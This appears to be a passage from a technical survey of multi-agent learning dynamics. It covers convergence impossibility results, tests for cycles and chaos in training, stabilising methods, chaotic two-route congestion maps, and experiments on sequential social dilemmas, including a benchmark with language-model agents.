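Six of the nine pure profiles are equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. That player can mix the two actions in any proportion without giving either player a reason to switch, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

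Suppose that some dynamic converges to this ring from everywhere. It would draw the whole space of mixed profiles into a thin band around the ring. But that space is solid, with no holes, and no continuous motion can pull it into a ring. Some starting points must therefore never lead to the equilibria. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the holes in a set that attracts or repels nearby paths.

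Ties in the payoffs create the ring. They make the game degenerate, which for two players means that some mixed strategy has more best replies than actions it uses. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and for each of these Milionis and colleagues construct a dynamic that converges in their sense. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium. But they also show that the impossibility holds for a range of games, including slightly altered versions of this one, if the chain recurrent profiles must be exactly the approximate equilibria. In the original game, the impossibility holds when the approximation allows each player to gain up to about 0.09 by switching, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness or memory, and some random rules do reach approximate equilibria.

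*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of convergence. The weakest requires every path to end at some equilibrium. The second also requires a score that falls along every path until the players reach equilibrium. The strictest further requires every equilibrium to be a resting point and all connected equilibria, such as those in the ring, to have the same score. The impossibility theorem rules out only the strictest. A dynamic that moves straight toward a chosen equilibrium satisfies the other two in every game, including the one with the ring.

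But the players would have to know an equilibrium before taking their first step. Biggar and colleagues prove that an efficient way to compute the steps of such a dynamic for every game would also give an efficient way to find equilibria. It would be enough to compute one step and then search the line it points along for an equilibrium, which takes little computation. Finding an equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every problem in that class. A second family of dynamics, which divides the space among several equilibria, has a similar difficulty.

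For nondegenerate games, the known obstacle to guaranteed convergence is therefore computation rather than the shape of the equilibrium set. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no dynamic with efficiently computable steps converges in every game, even in the weakest sense, unless PPAD problems are easy to solve. The conjecture is still open. It is hard to prove because a dynamic could need exponentially many steps to converge, so computing each step efficiently does not necessarily mean finding an equilibrium efficiently. Without a general guarantee of convergence, a forecaster has to check each system for cycles.

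### How to spot a cycle in training

Reward curves are a poor guide to whether learning cycles. In matching pennies, the two players' rewards add up to zero in every round, so the total stays flat even while their strategies cycle. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (Lovett and Fu, 2026) describes a game in which players choose positions on a line and compete for shares of a fixed resource, so total reward is again constant. A player's competitive reach determines how far from its position it can still win a share. In the three-player game, 97% of 10,000 random starts led to a cycle when the reach was 0.125. With a reach of 0.18, every run settled with the players apart, and with a reach of 0.05, every run settled with two players together and one alone.

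Plotting the policies themselves, with each run shown separately, reveals the difference. Lovett and Fu also trained independent Q-learners on the three-player game. Averaged over 75 trials, the final positions formed a diffuse spread that could be mistaken for noise. Individual runs showed lasting oscillations, and so did gradient learners at the same reach. A cycle that appears under two different learning rules is more likely to come from the game than from a fault in one of the rules.

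Return times are another useful sign. The experimenter saves a reference policy for each agent from late in training and measures how far the agent's current policy is from it. If the distance repeatedly dips towards zero at regular intervals, this suggests a closed loop. If the intervals grow by a constant factor, the run may be approaching a loop like the one in Shapley's game. In that game, when a stay at one profile ends, it has taken up about 32% of the run so far. An experimenter who checks only the last quarter of training could therefore see no change and easily conclude that the agents have settled.

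Repeating the run with smaller steps helps separate the game's own cycle from the effect of the step size. In the xy game with η = 0.1, a lap takes 63 steps and the distance from equilibrium grows by 37% per lap. With η = 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and the distance grows by only 3%. The outward spiral almost disappears but the rotation remains, so the rotation comes from the game. Small enough steps remove an oscillation caused by the step size alone, such as the population that alternates between two values under large multiplicative-weights steps. The smaller-step run has to cover the same number of laps, or a slow cycle will look like convergence.

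### Stopping the cycle, and what it costs

An extra-gradient step counteracts the outward drift by looking ahead. Both agents take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, then return to where they were and move along those gradients instead. In the xy game this gives

x ← x + η(y − ηx)
y ← y − η(x + ηy)

and the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by √(1 − η² + η⁴). At η = 0.1 it halves in about 139 steps, exactly where ordinary steps would have doubled it. The cost is a second gradient measurement per step, for which both agents have to make their trial moves together.

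An optimistic step avoids the second measurement by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the xy game with η = 0.1, it halves the distance to equilibrium in about 137 steps. Milionis and colleagues list both methods among those that provably reach equilibrium in zero-sum games. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves that a look-ahead version of multiplicative weights also reaches equilibrium when the equilibrium is unique, and shows that it gets close faster than the optimistic version of multiplicative weights.

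These methods correct for the drift that finite steps add, so they don't help when agents would move away from the equilibrium even with infinitely small steps. This happens in Shapley's game, where the replicator dynamics increase the distance from a nearby equilibrium by a factor of about e every six units of time. Direct calculation shows that extra-gradient steps of any size also move away from that equilibrium.

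Exploration can stop these cycles too. Leonardos and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, any amount of softmax exploration by every agent is enough in continuous time. With finite steps, exploration must also overcome the outward drift. If the two agents in matching pennies take steps of size η along the softmax equations, the temperature T must exceed about η/2 for them to approach equilibrium.

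Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give a condition that works in every game. Let N be the number of agents and δ the most that one agent's switch can change another's reward for a given action. If every agent's temperature satisfies

T > δ(N − 1)

then softmax Q-learning in continuous time has a single resting point and reaches it from any start in which every action has some chance. This removes path dependence as well as cycles. The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, at which each agent chooses better actions more often but still chooses the others.

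The condition can require far more exploration than the agents need. In Shapley's game it requires T above 1, although the resting point becomes stable to small disturbances at T = 1/6. With ten agents and δ = 1, it requires T above 9. At T = 9, an agent choosing between two actions whose payoffs differ by a full point would pick the better one only about 53% of the time.

Settling can also lower the agents' rewards. On the loop in Shapley's game, one player earns 1 and the other earns nothing, so their total is 1 per round. At the resting point, they choose letters at random and their total averages 2/3. Hussain and colleagues also study a game of three agents in a ring. Each agent earns 1 for showing heads when the agent before it shows tails, M for showing tails when that agent shows heads, and nothing when the two match. The agents' total is M + 1 at every profile on the game's six-profile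 loop, but always below 3 at the Nash equilibrium. With M = 9, the total is 10 on the loop and 2.7 at the equilibrium.

Hussain and colleagues prove that in games made up of two-player interactions, no-regret learners whose average policies approach an equilibrium earn at least as much in total as they would at that equilibrium. In the long run, each agent does at least as well as if it had always played its own average policy. The result does not determine how the total is divided, so one agent may earn less than at the equilibrium throughout. In 35 randomly generated games with five or seven players, average total reward fell as exploration rose, although not in every game.

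## Checking whether learning is chaotic

When learning follows a cycle, observing one full cycle is usually enough to predict the next, but this does not work when learning is chaotic. Researchers define chaos in several ways, two of which matter most for learning agents.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby runs separate. If two copies of a learning process start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

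d(t) ≈ d₀ exp(λt)

for as long as it stays small, and λ is the exponent. A negative λ means that the copies converge, as they do near a stable equilibrium. A positive λ limits how far ahead anyone can predict. At λ = 0.1, a forecaster who knows the starting policies to within one part in a million can predict them to within one part in a hundred for about 92 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only 69 steps.

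Chaos requires both a positive exponent and motion that stays within bounds. In the xy game from the previous section, gradient steps widen the gap between two runs exponentially, so λ is positive, but the learning isn't chaotic because both runs spiral outward without bound.

A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points (too many to put in even an infinite list) such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together again and again, but also keep moving apart. This set can be so thin that a random starting point almost never lands in it, so a system can be Li–Yorke chaotic even though nearly every run settles into a simple cycle. Li–Yorke chaos guarantees only that erratic paths exist, whereas the Lyapunov exponent describes the runs on which it is measured.

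### From rock-paper-scissors to random games

Matching pennies cannot be chaotic under the replicator dynamics, because its state consists of only two probabilities and paths in a plane cannot cross, which rules out chaos. Rock-paper-scissors has four free probabilities, two for each player. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer computed the Lyapunov exponents for this game when both players learn by replicator dynamics, and found that learning can be chaotic and never reach the equilibrium, as Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) recount in *The route to chaos in routing games*. In the zero-sum version, whether a path is chaotic depends on where it starts. Smaller learning steps would not remove this chaos, because the replicator dynamics already assume infinitely small steps.

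Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such cases are exceptional. They generated two-player games with 50 actions per player and random payoffs, which then stayed fixed while the players learned. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). Each player kept a score Q for every action, updated it by

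Q ← (1 − α)Q + expected payoff of the action

and chose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Here α is memory loss, the fraction of the old score that the player forgets at each step, and β is how strongly the player favours high scores. If an action always paid u, its score would settle at u/α and its weight at exp(βu/α). The ratio α/β therefore plays the same part as the temperature T in softmax Q-learning.

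Learning settled when memory was short and the game was close to zero-sum. It became cyclic or chaotic over a large range of settings with long memory and payoffs closer to uncorrelated. To measure the exponents, Galla and Farmer ran each game for 150,000 steps, then tracked how small disturbances grew or shrank in all 98 free probabilities. From the exponents they calculated the dimension of the motion, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe it. The dimension was highest with a moderately negative correlation (Γ near −0.6) and almost no memory loss. In the most complex runs, an action could be common for a while, then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Few of these runs gave a steady estimate of the dimension within a million steps, and Galla and Farmer left out the rest.

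Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the model to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They simulated games with two to five players. Larger games are harder to simulate because a payoff table for ten players with ten actions each would need 100 billion numbers, so for these they calculated when the resting point becomes unstable if the number of actions is very large. With unrelated payoffs and small learning steps, this happens when α/β falls below √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes payoffs are scaled so that an action's expected payoff against evenly randomising opponents has a standard deviation of 1.

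The last column of the table follows from their solution. It gives the ratio, at the threshold, of how often a player chooses an action whose payoff is one standard deviation above average to how often they choose an action with an average payoff.

| Players | Lowest α/β at which learning settles | Preference for the better action at that point |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.65 | 2.7 times |
| **3** | 2.33 | 2.0 times |
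| **10** | 4.95 | 1.4 times |

Large groups therefore settle only if everyone plays almost at random. In zero-sum games, two players settle with any memory loss, but with three or more players chaos occurs over a range of α/β. This doesn't contradict Leonardos and colleagues' proof that learning settles if every agent explores, however little, because the proof covers only games made up of two-player interactions.

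When memory was long, Sanders and colleagues usually found chaos instead of a single resting point if the payoffs were negatively correlated. If the payoffs were positively correlated, learning usually reached one of many resting points, which brings back the problem of equilibrium selection.

### Do random games resemble real ones?

In these games, each combination of actions has an independent payoff. But in most real games, similar actions have similar consequences, as when raising a price by one cent usually changes profit only slightly. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one family of learning rules and mainly games with many actions. Galla and Farmer report that laboratory experiments with people suggest an α/β of about 0.03, which could be in the chaotic range, but they warn that those experiments used games with few actions.

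Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, check for chaos without random sampling. They split any two-player game into a zero-sum part and a part in which both players get the same payoff. Under multiplicative weights, the zero-sum part makes a small cloud of starting points expand, and the shared-payoff part makes it contract. If the zero-sum part dominates strongly enough, the cloud's volume grows exponentially, so some runs that start close together must separate exponentially. The games that meet this condition make up a positive share of all two-player games, so chaos doesn't require payoffs that satisfy an exact equation.

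But Cheung and Tao's result concerns cumulative payoffs, and a growing difference in these may not show in behaviour. An agent will choose its leading action almost every time, whether the lead is 50 points or 60. Optimistic multiplicative weights has the opposite tendency and is chaotic, in the same sense, in games where both players get the same payoff. Optimistic steps adopted to stop a cycle in a zero-sum game may therefore make learning chaotic in a coordination game.

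A simple, orderly game can also produce chaos.

### A worked example: two routes

Suppose N drivers repeatedly choose between two routes, and a share x of them takes route 1. Each driver pays (1 − b)Nx on route 1 or bN(1 − x) on route 2. The costs are equal only when x = b, so the game has a single equilibrium split, which also minimises the drivers' total cost. Chotibut and colleagues studied what happens when all drivers use multiplicative weights with step size δ. The rule multiplies each route's weight by exp(−δ × cost), and route 1 costs N(x − b) more than route 2, so the new share is

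x ← x / [ x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)) ]

where a = δN is the step size scaled by the population. In terms of the log-odds L = ln(x/(1 − x)), the same map is

L ← L − a(x − b)

Near the equilibrium, a small change in L changes x by b(1 − b) times as much. Each round therefore multiplies a small deviation by

1 − ab(1 − b)

If ab(1 − b) is below 1, the deviation shrinks steadily. If it is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot the equilibrium, but by less each time. If it is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the equilibrium is unstable. The threshold of 2 is the step-size limit given earlier for the population whose members gain by choosing different actions, because that population follows the same map.

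When b = 0.4, the limit is a = 8.33. Just above it, the share alternates between two values. Because L returns to its starting value after two rounds, these values must differ from 0.4 by equal amounts in opposite directions. Solving the map for two such values at a = 10 gives about 69% and 11%. Direct calculation shows that this two-round cycle becomes unstable at about a = 13.7, where a four-round cycle replaces it. As a rises further, the cycle length keeps doubling until the share becomes chaotic.

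Chotibut and colleagues proved that if b is not exactly 1/2, a large enough a always produces Li–Yorke chaos. Their proof uses the theorem that a continuous map of an interval is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has a cycle of three rounds. Such a cycle must exist if some share rises in the first round but is below its starting value after the third. At a = 30, a starting share of 25% meets this condition, because it goes to 97%, then almost zero, then 16%. If b is exactly 1/2, no value of a produces chaos.

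The map also gives the Lyapunov exponent λ. Each round multiplies a tiny gap in L by |1 − ax(1 − x)|, and λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of this factor. With a = 35 and a starting x of 0.2, the first 13 rounds multiply the gap by about 260, so the estimate of λ is ln(260)/13, or about 0.43 per round. At that rate, a gap of one in a million grows a millionfold in about 32 rounds. A reliable estimate would need a much longer run.

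The same game shows why a proof of Li–Yorke chaos can mislead a forecaster. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) uses a result that almost every start leads to a cycle of n rounds if b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough. When b is 0.4, or 2/5, and a is very large, nearly everyone takes route 1 in two rounds out of five and route 2 in the other three. The map is still Li–Yorke chaotic, but a randomly started run would almost certainly end in this predictable cycle.

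Small steps would avoid all of this and reach the equilibrium. How small they must be depends on the population, because a is δN. With δ = 0.01 and b = 0.4, learning converges for 800 drivers but not for 900. Shrinking the steps over time can take many rounds to help. If δ falls as 1/√t, where t is the round number, a population of 1,000 stays above the limit for the first 14,400 rounds and a population of 10,000 for the first 1.44 million. Chotibut and colleagues note that if the population also grows, the system can stay chaotic forever.

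Learning can also be chaotic under rules other than multiplicative weights. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves Li–Yorke chaos for rules in which agents compare their payoffs with others'.

### When memory loss prevents chaos

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, added memory loss σ to the two-route game. The map becomes

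L ← (1 − σ)L − a(x − b)

so σ = 0 is multiplicative weights and σ = 1 means that drivers respond only to the last round. If a is large enough, almost every start leads to a two-round cycle when

(1 − σ)/(2 − σ) < b < 1/(2 − σ)

and learning is Li–Yorke chaotic when b is outside this interval. For b = 0.4, σ has to exceed 1/3 to prevent chaos at large a. In their simulations with b = 0.4, chaos appeared at a much larger a with σ = 0.25 than with σ = 0, and at σ = 0.5 raising a produced nothing more complicated than a two-round cycle.

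Memory loss does not restore convergence here, and it lowers the value of a at which oscillation begins. For two equally good routes, that value is 4(2 − σ), which falls from 8 with full memory to 6 at σ = 0.5. When the routes differ, memory loss also moves the resting point away from the equilibrium. But enough memory loss did make learning settle in the random games, because the steps there were small and overshooting was not the cause of the instability.

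### What stays predictable

The long-run average share of drivers on route 1 is exactly b, whether the run converges, cycles or is chaotic. After n rounds, L has changed by −a times the sum of all deviations from b. The map pushes shares near 0 or 1 back towards the middle, so L stays bounded, and so does the sum. The average deviation therefore shrinks to zero as n grows, because it is the sum divided by n.

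The average cost per driver is a different matter. If V is the long-run average of (x − b)², the total cost divided by its minimum is

1 + V/(b(1 − b))

and average regret is NV per round. In the two-round cycle at a = 10 and b = 0.4, V is about 0.085, so drivers pay about 35% more than at the equilibrium even though the average share is right. With two equally good routes and a very large a, nearly everyone switches route every round and the cost approaches twice the minimum.

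In the chaotic case, V comes from a natural invariant measure, a distribution over shares that the learning rule leaves unchanged from one round to the next and that gives the long-run frequencies for typical starting points in some region. A forecaster can approximate it by running the map for many rounds, discarding the early ones and making a histogram of the rest. Bielawski and colleagues (2026) show how such measures give long-run averages of payoff, social cost, regret and other continuous quantities. Any quantity linear in the share, such as the cost of one route, averages to its equilibrium value. Social cost and regret are convex in the share, so fluctuations can only raise their averages.

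One game can have more than one such distribution. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues found a stable four-round cycle and a stable six-round cycle in the same map. For many nearby values of b, the six-round cycle coexists with chaos instead. The starting share determines which cycle or chaotic region the drivers enter. Two runs can have the same average share but different average costs, so a forecaster who checks only the average share could miss the path dependence.

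In this map, two simulations are enough to find every attractor. When a is above 4, the curve that gives the next share has two turning points, at x = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/a), and at least one of them leads to each attractor. At a = 26, the two runs would start at about 4% and 96%. Bielawski and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds from each turning point and plotted the next 100. No such shortcut is known for large games, which need many random starts. Sanders and colleagues saw no coexisting cycles or chaotic attractors in their random games.

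With two agents instead of a population, chaos can depend on the agents being identical. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018) studies two agents who each choose between two routes and want to avoid each other. If they start with the same probabilities, they stay identical and follow the map above, including its chaos. If x and y are their probabilities of choosing route 1, the gap between their log-odds grows by a(x − y) per round. Any initial difference therefore grows until they take different routes, which is a stable equilibrium. Two copies of one program could stay in chaos if they start identically, even though a tiny random difference at the start would have ended it.

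### How to test for chaos in training

The basic test compares two runs that start almost identical. The experimenter copies the agents late in training and changes one policy in the copy by a small amount, such as 10⁻⁸ in 64-bit arithmetic. Both copies then train with the same random numbers while the experimenter records the distance between their action probabilities in a fixed set of situations. When this gap reaches about 10⁻⁴, the experimenter shrinks the difference back to 10⁻⁸ without changing its direction and continues. The average growth per step in the logarithm of the gap, excluding these resets, estimates λ.

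The resets matter because a gap can grow quickly even when learning isn't chaotic. Two nearly identical pairs of stag hunters on opposite sides of a separatrix move apart exponentially at first, but the growth stops once each pair nears its own equilibrium. When learning is chaotic, the gap grows again after every reset.

| What happens to the gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| **It shrinks exponentially** | Learning is approaching a stable equilibrium or cycle |
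| **It grows in proportion to time** | The runs follow neighbouring loops with different lap times, as in matching pennies |
| **It grows exponentially, but not after later resets** | The runs started near a separatrix |
| **It keeps growing exponentially after resets, within bounds** | Learning is chaotic |

Sampling noise can look like chaos, since two runs with different random seeds separate even if they start from identical policies. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes most of this effect, but a tiny policy difference can still make the runs draw different actions, which makes the gap between them jump. The best remedy, where possible, is to replace sampled rewards with expected payoffs. Otherwise, the experimenter can repeat the test with larger batches. Separation caused by noise should then shrink, while a positive λ caused by chaos should approach a stable value.

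Varying the step size then helps find the cause, as it does for cycles. If λ becomes negative at smaller step sizes, as in the two-route game, using smaller steps or dividing payoffs by the number of agents will remove the chaos. If λ per unit of learning time (the number of steps times their size) stays positive, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, the chaos comes from the game and the learning rule together.

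Even with a careful test, an experimenter can mistake a long transient for lasting chaos. Sanders and colleagues saw runs that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, especially when memory was long and payoffs were weakly positively correlated. They checked every 10,000 steps for a resting point or a cycle and classified a run as chaotic only if neither had appeared after 500,000 steps. Experimenters should therefore report how long a run stayed chaotic, and repeat the test from several starting points in case chaos coexists with a stable cycle.

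A chaotic run may also be impossible to reproduce on another computer, because processors and software versions round differently and chaos amplifies the differences. Cheung and Tao quote the researcher Ali Rahimi on a training system whose error rate went from under 25% to about 99.97% after someone changed a default rounding mode. The failure shows how much rounding can matter, though it does not by itself prove that the system was chaotic. If the twin test finds chaos, experimenters can still check a replication by comparing long-run averages and how often each policy occurs, even when the paths do not match.

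## Testing by experiment in sequential social dilemmas

The stag hunt has only two quantities to track, one probability for each agent, so we can draw its basins on a page. In one of the first experiments with deep learners, each agent's neural network had about 34,000 adjustable weights. Nobody can draw a separatrix in a space with that many dimensions, so a forecaster has to train the agents many times and count how often they reach each outcome.

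### What makes a game a sequential social dilemma

Many of these experiments use sequential social dilemmas, games with many steps in which the group does better if its members cooperate but each member has a reason to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defined them for two players. No single move in such a game amounts to cooperation, so the definition classifies whole policies by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies below one threshold count as cooperating, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

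The letters R, P, T and S keep their meanings from the prisoner's dilemma, but each now stands for the discounted return from a whole game. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, the returns meet four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **R > P** | Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection |
| **R > S** | Mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited |
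| **2R > T + S** | Mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns to exploit each other |
| **T > R or P > S** | Defecting pays against a cooperator (greed) or against a defector (fear) |

The last condition determines what kind of selection problem the agents face if each picks one of the two policies. With both greed and fear, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With fear alone, it is a stag hunt, which has a good equilibrium and a bad one. With greed alone, it is chicken, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Chicken has two pure equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector, and they differ in which agent defects and so gets the higher payoff.

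For larger groups, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced the payoff table with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots what an agent earns by cooperating, C(x), and by defecting, D(x), against x, the number of other agents that cooperate. Greed means D is above C when x is large, and fear means D is above C when x is small.

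Suppose five agents each play the stag hunt with all four others and average their payoffs. If x of the others hunt stag, an agent earns C(x) = x by hunting stag and D(x) = 3 by hunting hare. The two payoffs are equal at x = 3. An agent does better with stag if all four others hunt it and better with hare if fewer than three do, so all-stag and all-hare are both equilibria.

### Estimating payoffs from trained policies

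A designer cannot write down these curves for a video game, because the returns depend on how well the agents play. Leibo and colleagues therefore produced cooperators and defectors by training agents in different versions of the same game, some encouraging peaceful play and others aggression. They then drew policies from each set, matched them for an episode, and entered the rewards in the corresponding cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages stopped changing, which gave them an empirical payoff matrix.

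Hughes and colleagues changed the rules for selected agents instead. In a river-sharing game, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to clean the river, and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage cleaning. In an apple-harvesting game, they made some agents cooperators by preventing them from picking apples where few were left.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used written instructions to create the two types in their benchmark, *OpenSocialJax*. They told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. Five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna played versions of both games. They tested every number of cooperators from zero to five, with three random seeds for each number and five rounds of up to 400 steps per seed.

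In the harvesting game, defectors earned more than cooperators for every value of x, so the game had both greed and fear. The river game had greed but no fear. A lone cleaner among four defectors earned more than a defector in a group where nobody cleaned, because apples grow only if somebody cleans the river.

The river game therefore resembles a five-player game of chicken. Since C is above D at x = 0 and below it at x = 4, there must be an equilibrium in which between one and four agents cooperate. Any of the five agents could be the cooperators, so this equilibrium has five versions if one or four agents cooperate, and ten if two or three do. The diagram cannot show which version a group will reach.

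A Schelling diagram also leaves out policies that respond to what the others do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection is better against any fixed action, yet grim trigger can sustain cooperation. A harvesting game in which defection yields more reward at every x could likewise have cooperative equilibria if agents can punish overharvesting.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners on two games. In Gathering, each apple is worth 1 and grows back after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam. A hit earns no reward directly, but two hits remove the other player for a set time, leaving the apples to the shooter. The experiment varied the regrowth delay and the removal time. After 40 million steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce and removal was long, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When the estimated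 payoffs formed a dilemma at all, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and every wolf within a certain distance of the capture gets a reward. The wolves hunted together more often when this distance was larger and when a joint capture brought a larger reward relative to a lone one. Depending on these settings, the payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt.

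A larger neural network made agents more likely to defect in Gathering but less likely to defect in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which policy is harder to learn. Defecting is harder in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, while cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, because hunting in a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. The same change in the agents can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff matrix.

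These results show how settings affect average behaviour, but they cannot show path dependence because the plots average over runs. An average aggression of 50% in some setting could mean that every pair was moderately aggressive, or that half the pairs were peaceful and the other half constantly aggressive. Leibo and colleagues mention that two forms of cooperation emerged in Wolfpack. Either the wolves met first and then hunted, or one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. The paper does not report how often each form appeared, or whether both appeared under the same settings.

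### Cleanup and Harvest

The two games from Hughes and colleagues each have five players. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a field some distance away. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward, so an agent does best if others clean while it stays in the field. In Harvest, an empty spot has a 0.5% chance per step of regrowing an apple if one apple remains nearby, 2% if two remain, and 5% if three or more remain. If none remain, nothing grows back until the next episode. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

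Agents trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method, each pursued their own reward and failed to find outcomes that were good for the group in either game. The study focused on a change to the agents' rewards that improved these results. Its learning curves compare methods but do not list the end state of each run, so they cannot show whether some groups of ordinary learners did much better than others.

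The newer benchmark has the same limitation. Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, mostly in teams of five copies of one model. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent kept notes it could use in the next round. Over five rounds, fewer agents took on a larger share of the cleaning for nearly every model, and every team emptied the orchard before a round was over. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games, and its orchards lasted much longer than the others'.

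When one Claude agent played with four other models, it kept cleaning the river even though this lowered its own reward, but it stopped holding back from picking apples in the orchard. "Apples held back mostly go to others", it noted. The same model behaved differently with different partners, but this falls short of path dependence, which would require the same group to reach different outcomes in the same game. Guo and colleagues used only three seeds per model and gave each seed a new map and new hidden rules, so any difference between seeds could come from the game itself.

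### Failing to explore or choosing a bad equilibrium

A group of agents can end up with low rewards because they have reached a bad equilibrium, or because at least one of them could gain by changing its policy alone but hasn't discovered how. The second case is a failure to explore, and more exploration or training might fix it without any change in the others' behaviour.

The Schelling diagrams from Guo and colleagues give an example of each. A team that never cleans the river is not at an equilibrium, because any one agent would earn more by cleaning. Learners that stay there have failed to explore. This could easily happen in Cleanup, where an agent that cleans a little at the start of an episode still sees no apples and gets no reward. A team that strips the orchard is at an equilibrium, because an agent that holds back alone earns less.

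An experimenter can run two tests on a group that has settled into a poor outcome. The first is to freeze all the agents but one and retrain that one from several new starting points, with plenty of exploration. If it finds a policy that earns clearly more reward, the group was not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the group may be at one, although the retrained agent may also have missed a better policy.

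The second test starts the agents with cooperative policies, which the experimenter can train with a temporary group reward, and then continues training under the normal rewards. If cooperation lasts, the game has a good outcome that the original runs failed to reach. If cooperation breaks down, the learning rule does not sustain that form of cooperation, so starting the original runs closer to it would not have helped.

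### Outcomes run by run

Few studies of sequential social dilemmas report how each run ended. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) do so in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. They trained pairs of agents on Cleanup ten times with each method and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode. The table shows how many runs ended in each state in the harder version of the game, where cleaning fails half the time.

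| What the agents are rewarded for | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average reward of the pair** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Own reward, with penalties for inequality** | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| **Both agents' rewards, with a preference for equality** | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column combines two outcomes, because either agent could have become the cleaner, so the selfish learners may not be as consistent as they appear. The equality score that Wei and colleagues report for selfish learners implies that one agent received about 83% of the reward on average and the other about 17%, so two runs with the same total reward can differ in which agent received the larger share.

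The learners with penalties for inequality reached three different end states in the same game with the same algorithm. This is evidence of path dependence, but the run in which neither agent cleaned may have been a failure to explore, and longer training might have led some of the runs to the same end state. The experiment also changed the initial networks and the other random draws at the same time, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference.

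In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 deep Q-learners to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each only with its neighbours in a network. They did 100 runs on each of three types of network and plotted the final share of mutual defection in every run. Defection was more common when agents had more neighbours or when fewer steps separated them.

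In randomly wired networks where the average distance between agents was below 2.5 steps, all but one run ended with more than 80% mutual defection. The exception could indicate a second outcome, but every run used a different network, so something unusual about that network could also be the cause. Training again on the same network with new seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners and ran each setting with 20 seeds. Twenty runs are enough to reveal a common second outcome, but they report the averages with 95% confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty in the average and can exclude every actual result. If ten runs end in full cooperation and ten in no cooperation, the average is 50% and the interval is about 26% to 74%, although no run ended in that range.

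*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) also reports averages for each type of agent, in games where some agents earn more than others for the same item. In its Coins game, when an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses more on average than the taker gains. Independent Q-learners took coins of both colours, and their average return fell to zero. This suggests that mutual defection is a common end state, but the averages cannot rule out an occasional cooperative run.

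### Cross-play

The clearest evidence that one algorithm can produce incompatible outcomes comes from games where all players share the same reward. Agents usually train through self-play, learning together as a team. In cross-play, the experimenter pairs agents from separate training runs. If agents from two runs do well in self-play but badly in cross-play, the two teams have learned different ways of working together.

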